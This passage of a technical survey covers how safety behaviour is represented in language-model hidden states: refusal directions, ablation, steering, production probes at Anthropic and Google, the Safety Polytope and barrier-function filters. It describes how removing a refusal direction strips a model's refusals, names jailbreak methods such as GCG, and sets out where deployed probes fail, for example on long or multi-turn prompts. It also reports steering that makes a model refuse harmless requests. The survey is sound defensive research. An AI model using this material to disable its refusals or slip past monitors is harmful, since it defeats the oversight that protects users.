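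*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points out that some features do not fit on a single direction. It also describes the superposition hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. The concepts then interfere with each other slightly, so a push along one direction also changes the scores along many others.

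### One direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this behaviour in the hidden states of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average hidden states:

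r = mean(h on harmful instructions) − mean(h on harmless instructions)

They did this at every layer and at each template token marking the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. From these candidates, they picked the one vector that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions with the least change to other behaviour.

Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the component along r from all hidden states sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used a separate classifier to judge whether the replies were harmful.

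If one direction controls refusal, a natural first guess at the edge of a safe set is a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, which can be computed from 256 example prompts. Later work found this guess too simple because refusal has more than one direction and differs from harmfulness.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They required two things of a direction. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones unchanged. They then looked for whole cones of such directions:

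{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λ ≥ 0, not all zero}

The vectors b₁ to b_N are perpendicular to each other, and every direction in the cone has to meet both requirements. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured the effect of each on refusal. The weakest directions had considerably less effect in higher-dimensional cones, so the evidence for five dimensions is less solid than for two. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their hidden states have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, 1,536 in the smallest).

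The researchers found that removing one direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. They therefore defined a stricter test, in which two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the hidden state unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Several directions nearly passed this test and still influenced refusal. In the one model where the researchers removed several together, the effect grew with each direction removed. They caution that they trained all directions on the same target replies, and that other refusal regions may exist.

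The search also showed that the difference of averages contains more than refusal. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Qwen 2.5 14B normally scores 70.8. It scored 63.3 with the average-based direction removed and 67.9 with the gradient descent direction removed.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusing vague requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities. But steering with any of the 11 had much the same effect, and produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Using several directions can therefore improve a monitor even where it adds little to a controller. A safe set with several flat faces, called a polytope, can use all the directions at once.

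### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to test whether hidden states encode harmfulness or refusal. They compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token before the reply, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

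At each position they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored the mistakes by which average they resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the request reflected whether it was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the template, hidden states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. Arditi and colleagues had taken their direction from the template tokens, where, by Zhao and colleagues' results, hidden states mainly represented refusal.

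The difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, taken at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Shifting the hidden states of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction worked far less well on the other two models.

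To separate the two effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, a push along the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly". A push along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No", which suggests it triggers refusal without changing how the model classifies the request.

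When Zhao and colleagues moved the hidden states of harmful requests against the harmfulness direction, the model answered that the requests could not cause harm. A filter that moves a prompt's hidden state from the harmful group to the harmless one could have the same effect. The filter's score would improve, but the model would lose the signal that would have led it to refuse. It therefore matters whether a safe set is defined by the harmfulness of requests or of replies, because a refusal of a harmful request is a safe reply, but its hidden states may lie close to those of harmful requests.

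Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness score into a detector, which needs only 200 example prompts and classifies a request by the sign of s averaged over all layers. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 91.6% of the harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, against 50.0% for Llama Guard 3, a language model trained as a safety classifier. It also did better on one class of disguised harmful prompts (75.0% against 17.8%) but worse on another (53.5% against 91.4%). In a separate test, the harmfulness score hardly changed when the team fine-tuned a model until it accepted harmful requests. The score is therefore a promising input for a filter, but the detector's results are too uneven for it to serve as a reliable boundary.

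### Four interventions

The simplest intervention, activation addition, is the fixed push h + k v with the difference of averages r as v. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the hidden state has along a direction. With r̂ for r scaled to length one,

h_new = h − (r̂·h) r̂

Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and token position, because later layers could otherwise write the component back.

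Conditional steering adds a vector only when a score passes a threshold τ:

h_new = h + k v if s(h) > τ, otherwise h_new = h

The score and the vector can use different directions. Given the results of Zhao and colleagues, a sensible design would score harmfulness at the end of the request and add the refusal direction if the score is high.

Circuit breakers change the model's weights. Fine-tuning compares the hidden states of the new model with those of a frozen copy of the original, and minimises a loss with two parts:

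loss = a · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful texts + c · ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless texts

The first part pushes the hidden states for harmful texts at least 90 degrees away from their old directions, so the later layers no longer receive the vectors they would have turned into harmful output. The second part keeps everything else as it was. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this method short-circuiting, credits it to Zou and colleagues (2024), and groups it with other methods that fine-tune a model using a loss on its internals. In control terms, circuit breakers change the system itself, and no controller runs afterward.

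Activation addition runs during generation, but it is open-loop control, meaning that the control input does not depend on the measured state. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it switches on at a set time however warm the room is, while a thermostat is closed-loop because it responds to the measured temperature. In the steering formula in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026), the added vector stays the same while the model's hidden state changes from token to token.

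A small example shows the cost. Suppose that a hidden state is safe when its component along r̂ is at least 2, and compare three ways of correcting it:

| Component before | Always add 3 | Add 3 only if below 2 | Add just enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The fixed push disturbs the first state for no reason, moves the second further than it needs to go and leaves the third unsafe. Adding a condition fixes only the first problem. The last column adjusts the size of the push as well, which for a linear probe b(h) = w·h + c gives

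h_new = h + max(0, −b(h)) w / ‖w‖²

This is the safety filter for a flat boundary, without predicting where the state goes next. Directional ablation is also closed-loop in a narrow sense, because the amount it removes depends on the hidden state h. But it sets the component along the ablated direction to zero in every context, even when no intervention is needed.

### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector can also weaken a model's safety when its purpose is unrelated to safety. Li and colleagues steered six models from three families with vectors for various behavioural traits, none chosen for a link to refusal, and measured how often attacks succeeded. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

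In the five models with at least seven billion parameters, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variance in its effect under one type of adversarial prompt. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made the models easier to misuse. The relationship was absent in the smallest model, which had three billion parameters. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction also caused more refusals of harmless requests.

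The researchers then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. This shrank the change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% on average in the larger models. They suggest that refusal may occupy several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so removing one leaves others in place. They also suggest that later layers may recreate the removed component.

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) learns which direction to remove from a steering vector. The optimisation minimises the loss of refusal on harmful prompts while limiting changes to the vector's intended effect and any rise in false refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering had raised the average attack success rate from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the standard refusal direction lowered it to 10.8%, and removing the learned one lowered it to 2.3%. On two Qwen models,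 the rate fell below that of the unsteered model. Because the problem is nonconvex, the method cannot guarantee the best solution or exact compliance with the limits. The experiments covered only three traits.

The repaired vector is still the same at every token. A closed-loop filter changes hidden states less often, but the vectors it adds may also overlap with refusal. Its designers therefore have to measure refusal separately, because the score that the filter enforces does not measure damage to refusal.

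### Probes in production

By January 2026, two large developers had described probes that monitor hidden states in deployed models. Both use the probes only to detect harmful exchanges, and neither corrects the hidden states.

Anthropic's earlier system used separate language models to read the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that this system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the newer system of Cunningham and colleagues, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

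Training such a probe raises a problem that also arises with filters. Each exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless words and then diverge. A standard loss would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores z over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ). Here τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions with high scores then dominate the loss, and the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. In reachability terms, they train the probe to recognise failure once it appears and deliberately not to predict it.

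Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, a probe that used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the harmful ones, close to the result of a fine-tuned classifier. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, which is a reason to be cautious about filters that read only one layer.

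In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Human testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. The refusal rate and the testers' result both measure the probe and the classifier together, so they are weak evidence of how the probe would perform alone.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The researchers trained most probes on short prompts, because training on long ones required 22 times the resources, and then tested them on different kinds of data. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of short harmful prompts and 99.13% of long ones.

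Averaging explains much of this failure. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 100 tokens has one nine-thousandth of the weight in the average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests instead takes the highest score over any window of ten tokens. It missed 3.03% of the long harmful prompts, but it raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. It also missed 26.25% of harmful conversations that unfolded over several turns, and the researchers say their techniques do little against adversaries who adapt to the defence.

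Probes also appear to respond to the subject of a text, not only its purpose. The averaging probe wrongly flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts but 11.41% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. These errors could mean that the probes learned surface patterns, or that even a good classifier would struggle to tell these harmless requests from harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged 14.09% of the same security questions.

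## Learning a safe region from labelled hidden states

A probe with one flat boundary can draw only one distinction, but harm takes many forms. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) therefore introduces SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that learns several boundaries at once from texts labelled safe or unsafe. The hidden states on the safe side of every boundary form a polytope, a region with flat faces.

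An example shows why one boundary may not be enough. Suppose that a hidden state has two entries, one for violence and one for private information, and that a text is unsafe when either entry exceeds 1. Then (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2) are unsafe, while (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9) are safe. No straight line separates the unsafe states from the safe ones, because the point (0.6, 0.6) lies on both the segment joining the unsafe states and the segment joining the safe ones. Two lines, one for each entry, can separate them.

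### Constrained decision processes

SaP starts from the constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under limits. At each step an agent in state x takes an action a, which earns a reward r and incurs several costs c₁, c₂ and so on. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping each expected cost within a budget ξ:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cⱼ(xₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξⱼ for every j

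Here γ is a discount that makes later steps count for less. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy, the rule that picks actions. Costs are kept separate from reward because, if safety were only one more term in the reward, a sufficiently helpful answer could score well despite being dangerous.

Nobody can write down the costs for language, so they have to be learned from examples. Chen and colleagues build on a result by Lindner and colleagues (2024), who describe each policy by the average features of the trajectories it produces and assume that costs are linear in those features. Under this assumption, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. For example, if two policies have expected costs of 3 and 5 and the budget is 6, choosing between them by a coin flip gives an expected cost of 4. The mixtures of known safe policies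 form a polytope inside the true safe set.

This result motivates SaP but doesn't prove that it works. Each point in Lindner and colleagues' setting represents a whole policy, averaged over everything it does, whereas each point in SaP represents a single hidden state, and the average of two safe hidden states may be a vector that no text produces. Chen and colleagues appeal to the linear representation hypothesis to justify flat boundaries for individual states. SaP also learns from unsafe examples, which puts the boundary somewhere between the safe and unsafe states. SaP therefore lacks the caution of the original polytope, which contained only mixtures of policies already known to be safe.

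### Training the polytope

Chen and colleagues train on labelled hidden states. In one set of experiments, they take the hidden state at the last word of each answer in BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 annotated question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm. For defence against attacks, they run the model on adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and attack methods. They record the hidden state at layer 20 for every token of the reply and give each one the label of the whole reply.

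An opening such as "Sure, here is" therefore counts as unsafe whenever a harmful answer followed it. Cunningham and colleagues designed the loss for their production probe to avoid this. Such labelling may help a filter, since the polytope can learn to react before the harmful part. But the labels conflict when the same opening leads to a harmful answer in one reply and a harmless one in another.

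The hidden state h then passes through a concept encoder, a single layer that produces 16,384 features:

f(h) = max(0, W h + c)

A penalty on the size of the features pushes most of them to zero for any given text. The aim is to separate concepts that share the same entries of h. Each face of the polytope, called a facet, is a linear condition on these features. In the notation used so far, facet k has the function

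b_k(h) = ξ_k − φ_k·f(h)

and a state is safe if b_k(h) ≥ 0 for all K facets. Training fits the directions φ_k, the thresholds ξ_k and the encoder together, with a hinge loss:

- for a safe state, the sum over all k of max(0, κ − b_k(h))
- for an unsafe state, max(0, κ + b_z(h)) for one chosen facet z

The loss for a safe state reaches zero only when the state clears every boundary by the margin κ. An unsafe state has to be on the wrong side of at least one boundary by the same margin. Lindner and colleagues computed the polytope directly, but that would be infeasible for hidden states this large, because the computation required grows as the number of examples to the power of half the dimension. For 1,000 states of 4,096 entries each, that is 10^6144.

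Training first assigns each unsafe state to the facet z that it violates most. One facet could end up with every unsafe state this way, so training then moves randomly chosen states to other facets they also violate, until the assignments are at least as spread out as an even split over √K facets. With K = 30 facets, that means an even split over about 5.5. Chen and colleagues observe that many facets stay inactive and suspect that the loss makes poor use of them.

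The region is a polytope only in the space of the 16,384 features. In the space of hidden states, its faces bend where a feature switches on or off. Tran and colleagues describe SaP as limited to linear classifiers, but its classifiers are linear only in the features.

Chen and colleagues also state how many labelled examples are enough to learn a polytope with K facets and margin μ, if the error may be at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

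examples = O( (1/ε²) · ( (K log K / μ²) · log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) )

The dimension of the space does not appear in the bound, which is encouraging for vectors with thousands of entries. But the bound assumes that some polytope separates the two groups perfectly and that training can find it. It also covers only the classification of new examples, not what happens after a correction.

### Moving an unsafe state back

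During generation, SaP checks the hidden state at layer 20 for each new token. If every b_k is zero or positive, the model continues as usual. Otherwise SaP looks for the nearest state h to the original h₀ that satisfies all the constraints:

minimise ‖h − h₀‖₁ subject to b_k(h) ≥ 0 for every k

The distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries. The problem resembles the safety filter from robotics, but it has no model of motion. SaP corrects the current state without accounting for where the next token will take it, so even an exact solution would not make the polytope forward invariant.

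Because the boundaries bend, the one-line formula for a flat boundary does not apply. Chen and colleagues instead take 100 gradient steps to reduce a weighted sum:

‖h − h₀‖₁ + λ_unsafe Σ max(0, −b_k(h)) − λ_safe Σ max(0, b_k(h))

The second term penalises broken constraints, and the third rewards moving deeper into the safe region. The final state can still lie outside the polytope. The weights also vary widely between models. The value of λ_unsafe is 4 for Llama2-7B, 0.25 for Ministral-8B and 10 for Qwen2-1.5B, while λ_safe is 0.0001, 0 and 5,000 respectively. A user with a new model would have to find suitable values by trial. Searching for a corrected state is also slow. Tran and colleagues measured about 191 milliseconds for each corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B.

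### Results against attacks

Chen and colleagues tested these three models against nine attack methods. Eight come from HarmBench, including GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes it comply. The ninth, Adaptive Attack, comes from separate work, and they ran it on a different benchmark, JailbreakBench. For each model, they trained the polytope on the three HarmBench attacks that worked best against that model, using 80% of the attack strings, then evaluated it on all nine. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

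| Model | Attack success, undefended | With SaP | MMLU, undefended | With SaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The average for Qwen2 combines very different results across attacks. Adaptive Attack succeeded every time with or without SaP, while the other eight attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average with SaP. On Ministral, SaP reduced the success rate of Adaptive Attack from 100% to 14%.

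Chen and colleagues qualify the Ministral figures by noting that the corrected model wrote incoherent text under many attacks. A judge that looks for harmful answers counts such text as a successful defence, though a user would rather have a clear refusal. The correction evidently moved the hidden state away from harmful answers, but not to a state from which the model refuses. The problem did not show up in ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades replies over two turns, Ministral's score rose from 7.26 to 8.33 with SaP, though Qwen2's fell from 6.03 to 5.49.

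Another experiment used the same polytopes, but instead of steering the model, the system wrote "Sorry" whenever a polytope flagged a token. On Ministral this stopped almost every attack, but MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to chance for four options, so the polytope was flagging a lot of harmless text. A likely reason is that its training data consisted only of replies to attacks. The safe examples were failed attacks, presumably mostly refusals, so an ordinary helpful answer might resemble a successful attack more than a failed one. With steering, accuracy stayed at 63.3%, so the corrections can't have changed many answers. On Llama2 and Qwen2, writing "Sorry" lowered accuracy by less than two points.

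### A better classifier and a weaker defence

Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with about as many parameters as SaP to classify the same hidden states, and steered with it in the same way. The network was the better classifier on all three models and the weaker defence on all three. (Its attack success rates below are averages of the results for the nine attacks.)

| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, network | Attack success, polytope | Attack success, network |
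|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.24% | 97.28% | 0.26% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.82% | 92.90% | 3.25% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 83.96% | 87.56% | 11.81% | 16.4% |

On Ministral, steering with the network made one attack, AutoPrompt, more successful than it had been with no defence at all (74.3% against 48.3%).

A learned function can classify states accurately but defend poorly, because the defence also depends on where the boundary lies between the safe and unsafe examples. Suppose that safe states lie near 0 along some direction and unsafe ones near 10. Boundaries at 1 and 9 both classify every example correctly. But a filter that moves an unsafe state just across the boundary leaves it close to the unsafe examples if the boundary is at 9, and brings it close to the safe ones if the boundary is at 1. The margin in SaP's loss discourages boundaries that lie close to either group.

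Steering also needs a useful gradient. The network was trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which turns the score into a probability. When the network is 99.995% sure that a state is unsafe, a small change to the score moves that probability by almost nothing, so a filter that follows the probability has very little gradient to use. The violation of a SaP facet keeps the same slope with respect to its features no matter how far the state is outside the facet. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues encountered a related problem with barrier-based filters for robots.

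Chen and colleagues instead conclude from the comparison that an explicit geometric model of the safe region is essential. Their experiment can't establish this, because the polytope and the network differ in shape, loss and margin. Other results suggest that flat facets don't explain the polytope's advantage. When Chen and colleagues removed the concept encoder, so that the safe region really was a polytope of hidden states, attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.5% of the time across seven HarmBench methods, which is no better than the undefended model's rate of about 48%. With the encoder, 1.7% succeeded. On Llama2, the encoder accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in attack success. Only Qwen2 was equally well protected without it, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be because its hidden states have 1,536 entries instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues later obtained strong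 defences from curved barrier functions trained with a hinge loss, so the loss may matter more than the flatness.

### What the facets respond to

Since nobody tells SaP which category of harm a text belongs to, any specialisation among the facets has to emerge in training. Chen and colleagues looked for it in a polytope with 50 facets trained on all of BeaverTails. For every facet and every category, they computed the mutual information between how strongly a text violated the facet and whether it carried the category's unsafe label. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.)

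Without the concept encoder, individual facets responded to many categories. Facet 36, for example, scored above 0.93 for eight categories. With the encoder, facets more often scored high for only one category. These scores are relative, because Chen and colleagues divided each category's values by the largest value in that category. A score of 1 therefore marks the most informative facet for a category, even if the relationship is weak.

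In a second test, Chen and colleagues masked the context around particular terms in BeaverTails examples about child abuse and measured how much each facet's response changed. Facet 7 responded to kidnapping, facet 22 mainly to sexual content and facet 26 mainly to bullying. On examples about terrorism, some facets responded to a single concept and others to several. These results can help an engineer understand why the filter intervened. However, they show that the facets respond to subject matter, and a news report and a set of instructions can share a subject. The production probes at Anthropic and Google had trouble distinguishing between such texts.

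### How many constraints, and what shape?

In the defence experiments, 20 facets were enough to cut attack success on Llama2 to below 0.1% across seven HarmBench methods, while defence of the other two models kept improving up to about 30 facets. Adding facets improved classification far less. On the full BeaverTails data for Llama2, a single facet classified 81.2% of texts correctly, compared with 82.2% for the chosen polytope and 83.9% for an ordinary neural network.

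Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, examined the number of facets (K) more closely by training a separate set of constraints for each BeaverTails category. With random starting directions, the best K for Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25. Many of the extra constraints were redundant. For violence and discrimination, an unsafe text violated more constraints as K grew, but accuracy stayed flat.

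They then replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that has to rebuild the hidden state from a small number of active features:

loss = ‖decode(f(h)) − h‖² + λ ‖f(h)‖₁

The first term discourages the encoder from discarding parts of the hidden state that aren't needed to predict the safety labels. Uehara and colleagues group the unsafe examples into clusters in the feature space and start one constraint in the direction of each cluster. On Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure ended with two planes for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies between about 95% and 99%. One category needed three planes, and the last has no result.

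Two planes per category would make the check fast and easy to inspect, and Uehara and colleagues take the result as suggestive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Two features of the procedure weaken that evidence. The score used to choose the number of clusters is defined only for two or more, so it could not have selected a single plane, which might work just as well. They also never varied the number of randomly initialized planes on Qwen3.5-9B, so we don't know whether random directions would need more than two planes there. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, where they can compare, the simplification sometimes reduced accuracy. For child abuse, accuracy was 83.3% with two planes and sparse features, compared with 93.1% with five planes and random directions.

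Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing planes with cones. A cone has a tip a, an axis direction φ of length one and an opening angle α, and a state z in feature space is unsafe if it lies inside:

(z − a)·φ − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0

At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a half-space, so training can produce either a narrow region or a flat boundary. Training tended to open the cones to 90 degrees. To prevent this, Uehara and colleagues first trained the axis, then the angle, and then both together. The learned angle was about 50 degrees for some categories, such as child abuse and self-harm, and between 70 and 90 degrees for most.

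When a single model with 36 constraints covered all categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and planes 94.0%. Shape may explain only part of this gap, because the cones' axes all had length one, whereas the planes' directions ranged in length from 4.9 to 17.3, which gave the constraints unequal weight. Cylinders, whose axes also had length one, reached 95.0%, even though 27 of their 36 radii had shrunk to zero, leaving little more than pairs of parallel planes.

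All these accuracies come from test texts of the same kind as the training texts. Uehara and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks and did not steer with the cones. They tested a polytope as a filter for Qwen2-1.5B on 482 prompts. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful ones allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. They read hidden states after the model's last layer, which suits a detector but would be a poor place to steer, because a correction there affects only the choice of the next token and never enters the cache. In the original SaP experiments, a more accurate classifier gave a weaker defence, so the cones' extra accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would defend.

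### Two re-runs

Two teams have tested SaP as a baseline for their own methods, and both got much worse results from it than Chen and colleagues did. Tran and colleagues report results for Adaptive Attack separately from those for nine HarmBench attacks. The table splits Chen and colleagues' results in the same way, with averages over the eight HarmBench attacks they used.

| Model and attacks | Original, undefended | Original, SaP | Re-run, undefended | Re-run, SaP |
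|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, HarmBench | 7.03% | 0.05% | 6.06% | 6.88% |
| Llama2-7B, Adaptive Attack | 60% | 2% | 72% | 76% |
| Ministral-8B, HarmBench | 50.24% | 1.66% | 51.19% | 23.91% |
| Ministral-8B, Adaptive Attack | 100% | 14% | 74% | 70% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, HarmBench | 18.52% | 0.79% | 23.89% | 5.35% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, Adaptive Attack | 100% | 100% | 62% | 63.33% |

The attack success rates on HarmBench without a defence are similar in both studies, so the attacks were about equally strong and the difference comes from the defence. The judge is also unlikely to be the cause, since both teams followed the HarmBench benchmark.

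Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to how they split the data. They trained SaP on 320 harmful behaviours and tested it on 80 others. Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of the attack strings from the attack methods used in training, but the same behaviour could appear in training with one attack and in testing with another. A polytope that had learned to recognise the behaviour's subject would then look more robust than it was.

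The mix of training examples also changed, which may matter most for Llama2. Chen and colleagues trained on the three strongest attacks, which succeeded against Llama2 about 18% of the time on average. Tran and colleagues trained on all nine attacks, and only 3.6% of the resulting hidden states were unsafe. With so few unsafe examples, a learned region can fit the data well even if it classifies almost everything as safe, which would explain why SaP gave Llama2 no protection. The shortage of unsafe examples can't explain the Ministral result, because 54% of that model's states were unsafe.

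A third difference is the steering. Tran and colleagues used λ_unsafe = 2 and λ_safe = 0.0001 for every model and divided the distance term by the number of entries in the hidden state. Attack success barely changed when they varied λ_unsafe from 1 to 20, but they tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which Chen and colleagues did not use. It is therefore unclear whether the original settings would have protected Ministral better on held-out behaviours, or whether they worked partly by making the model's text incoherent.

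None of this fully explains why Adaptive Attack on Llama2 succeeded 2% of the time in one study and 76% in the other. Neither team trained on that attack, and Chen and colleagues ran it on a separate benchmark, so overlap between training and test behaviours is a less obvious explanation.

In the second re-run, *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) used SaP for a different task, predicting whether a completion will turn out unsafe. On BeaverTails prompts with Llama2-7B, SaP caught 100% of the unsafe completions but correctly passed only 0.47% of the safe ones. About 14% of the completions were unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every completion would have been almost as accurate.

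Karnik and Bansal defined harm much more narrowly. Their labels came from a classifier for offensive language trained on some 58 million tweets, so polite instructions for making a poison may be labelled safe and a quoted insult unsafe. They kept SaP's default settings and gave unsafe examples double weight, although Chen and colleagues report that the best margin depends heavily on the model and the data. For Llama2, the best margin ranged from 0.5 to 20 across the BeaverTails categories.

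These differences make a poor result unsurprising, but they don't explain why the polytope flagged nearly everything. SaP's loss counts a safe example once for every facet and an unsafe one only once, and most of the examples were safe, so a polytope that fails to learn should pass nearly everything. One possible cause is that the monitor checks every token and flags the whole completion after a single alarm. A false-alarm rate of 5% per token would then flag more than 99% of harmless 100-token completions, if errors are independent. Karnik and Bansal do not test this or any other explanation.

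They also steered with SaP, using only prompts that had led to offensive completions. Although the polytope had flagged almost every text, steering with it made just 19.0% of the completions inoffensive on Llama2-7B. Across five models, the figure ranged from 11.7% to 40.3%.

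## Barrier functions that correct the hidden state at each token

SaP moves an unsafe hidden state back to the safe region without modelling how the state changes from one token to the next. The barrier condition from robotics accounts for how a state changes over time, and two methods apply it to text generation. CBF-LLM tests candidate tokens before the model picks one, and BarrierSteer edits the hidden state.

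### Testing tokens before the draw

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far as the state. A separate classifier gives each text x a score b(x), which is positive if the text is acceptable. In their experiments the classifier rates sentiment, and b is the probability that the text is positive minus the larger of the probabilities that it is negative or neutral. For each candidate token, the filter appends the token to the text and tests the discrete-time barrier condition:

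b(x + token) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x)

The filter sets the probability of each token that fails to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With γ = 1, the filter is a plain blocklist that rejects only tokens that make the score negative. With a smaller γ, it also rejects tokens that lower the score too quickly. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that the filtered distribution is at least as close to the model's own, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, as any other distribution over the permitted tokens.

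Because the filter scores the actual next text, its guarantee covers jumps between tokens. If the score starts at zero or above and at least one token passes at every step, the score never becomes negative. But the classifier was trained on complete texts and may give the wrong score to a fragment such as "It is a". The filter can also block a sentence because of how it begins, even if the complete sentence would be acceptable.

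In the first experiment, Llama 3 8B continued one opening sentence 100 times. The blocklist rejected about 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for γ = 0.8 and 162 for γ = 0.3, so intervening earlier reduced the number of interventions. The advantage was less consistent in the 2025 paper, which used 50 openings from Reddit. The blocklist rejected 368 tokens per text, and most other settings rejected between 299 and 575. The strictest setting, under which the score may never fall, rejected about 10,500. It raised the rating for positive content from 0.24 to 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 1, but slowed generation from 0.11 to 0.55 seconds per token. Neither paper tests harmful requests. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions* (Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka) uses the same filter to keep a model on topic.

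### Training the barriers

Tran and colleagues designed BarrierSteer to avoid running a separate text classifier during generation. They collected replies to adversarial prompts, labelled each reply with HarmBench's classifier and copied that label to the layer-20 hidden state of every token in the reply, as Chen and colleagues did for SaP. The 320 training behaviours and nine attack methods yielded about 2.75 million labelled states per model.

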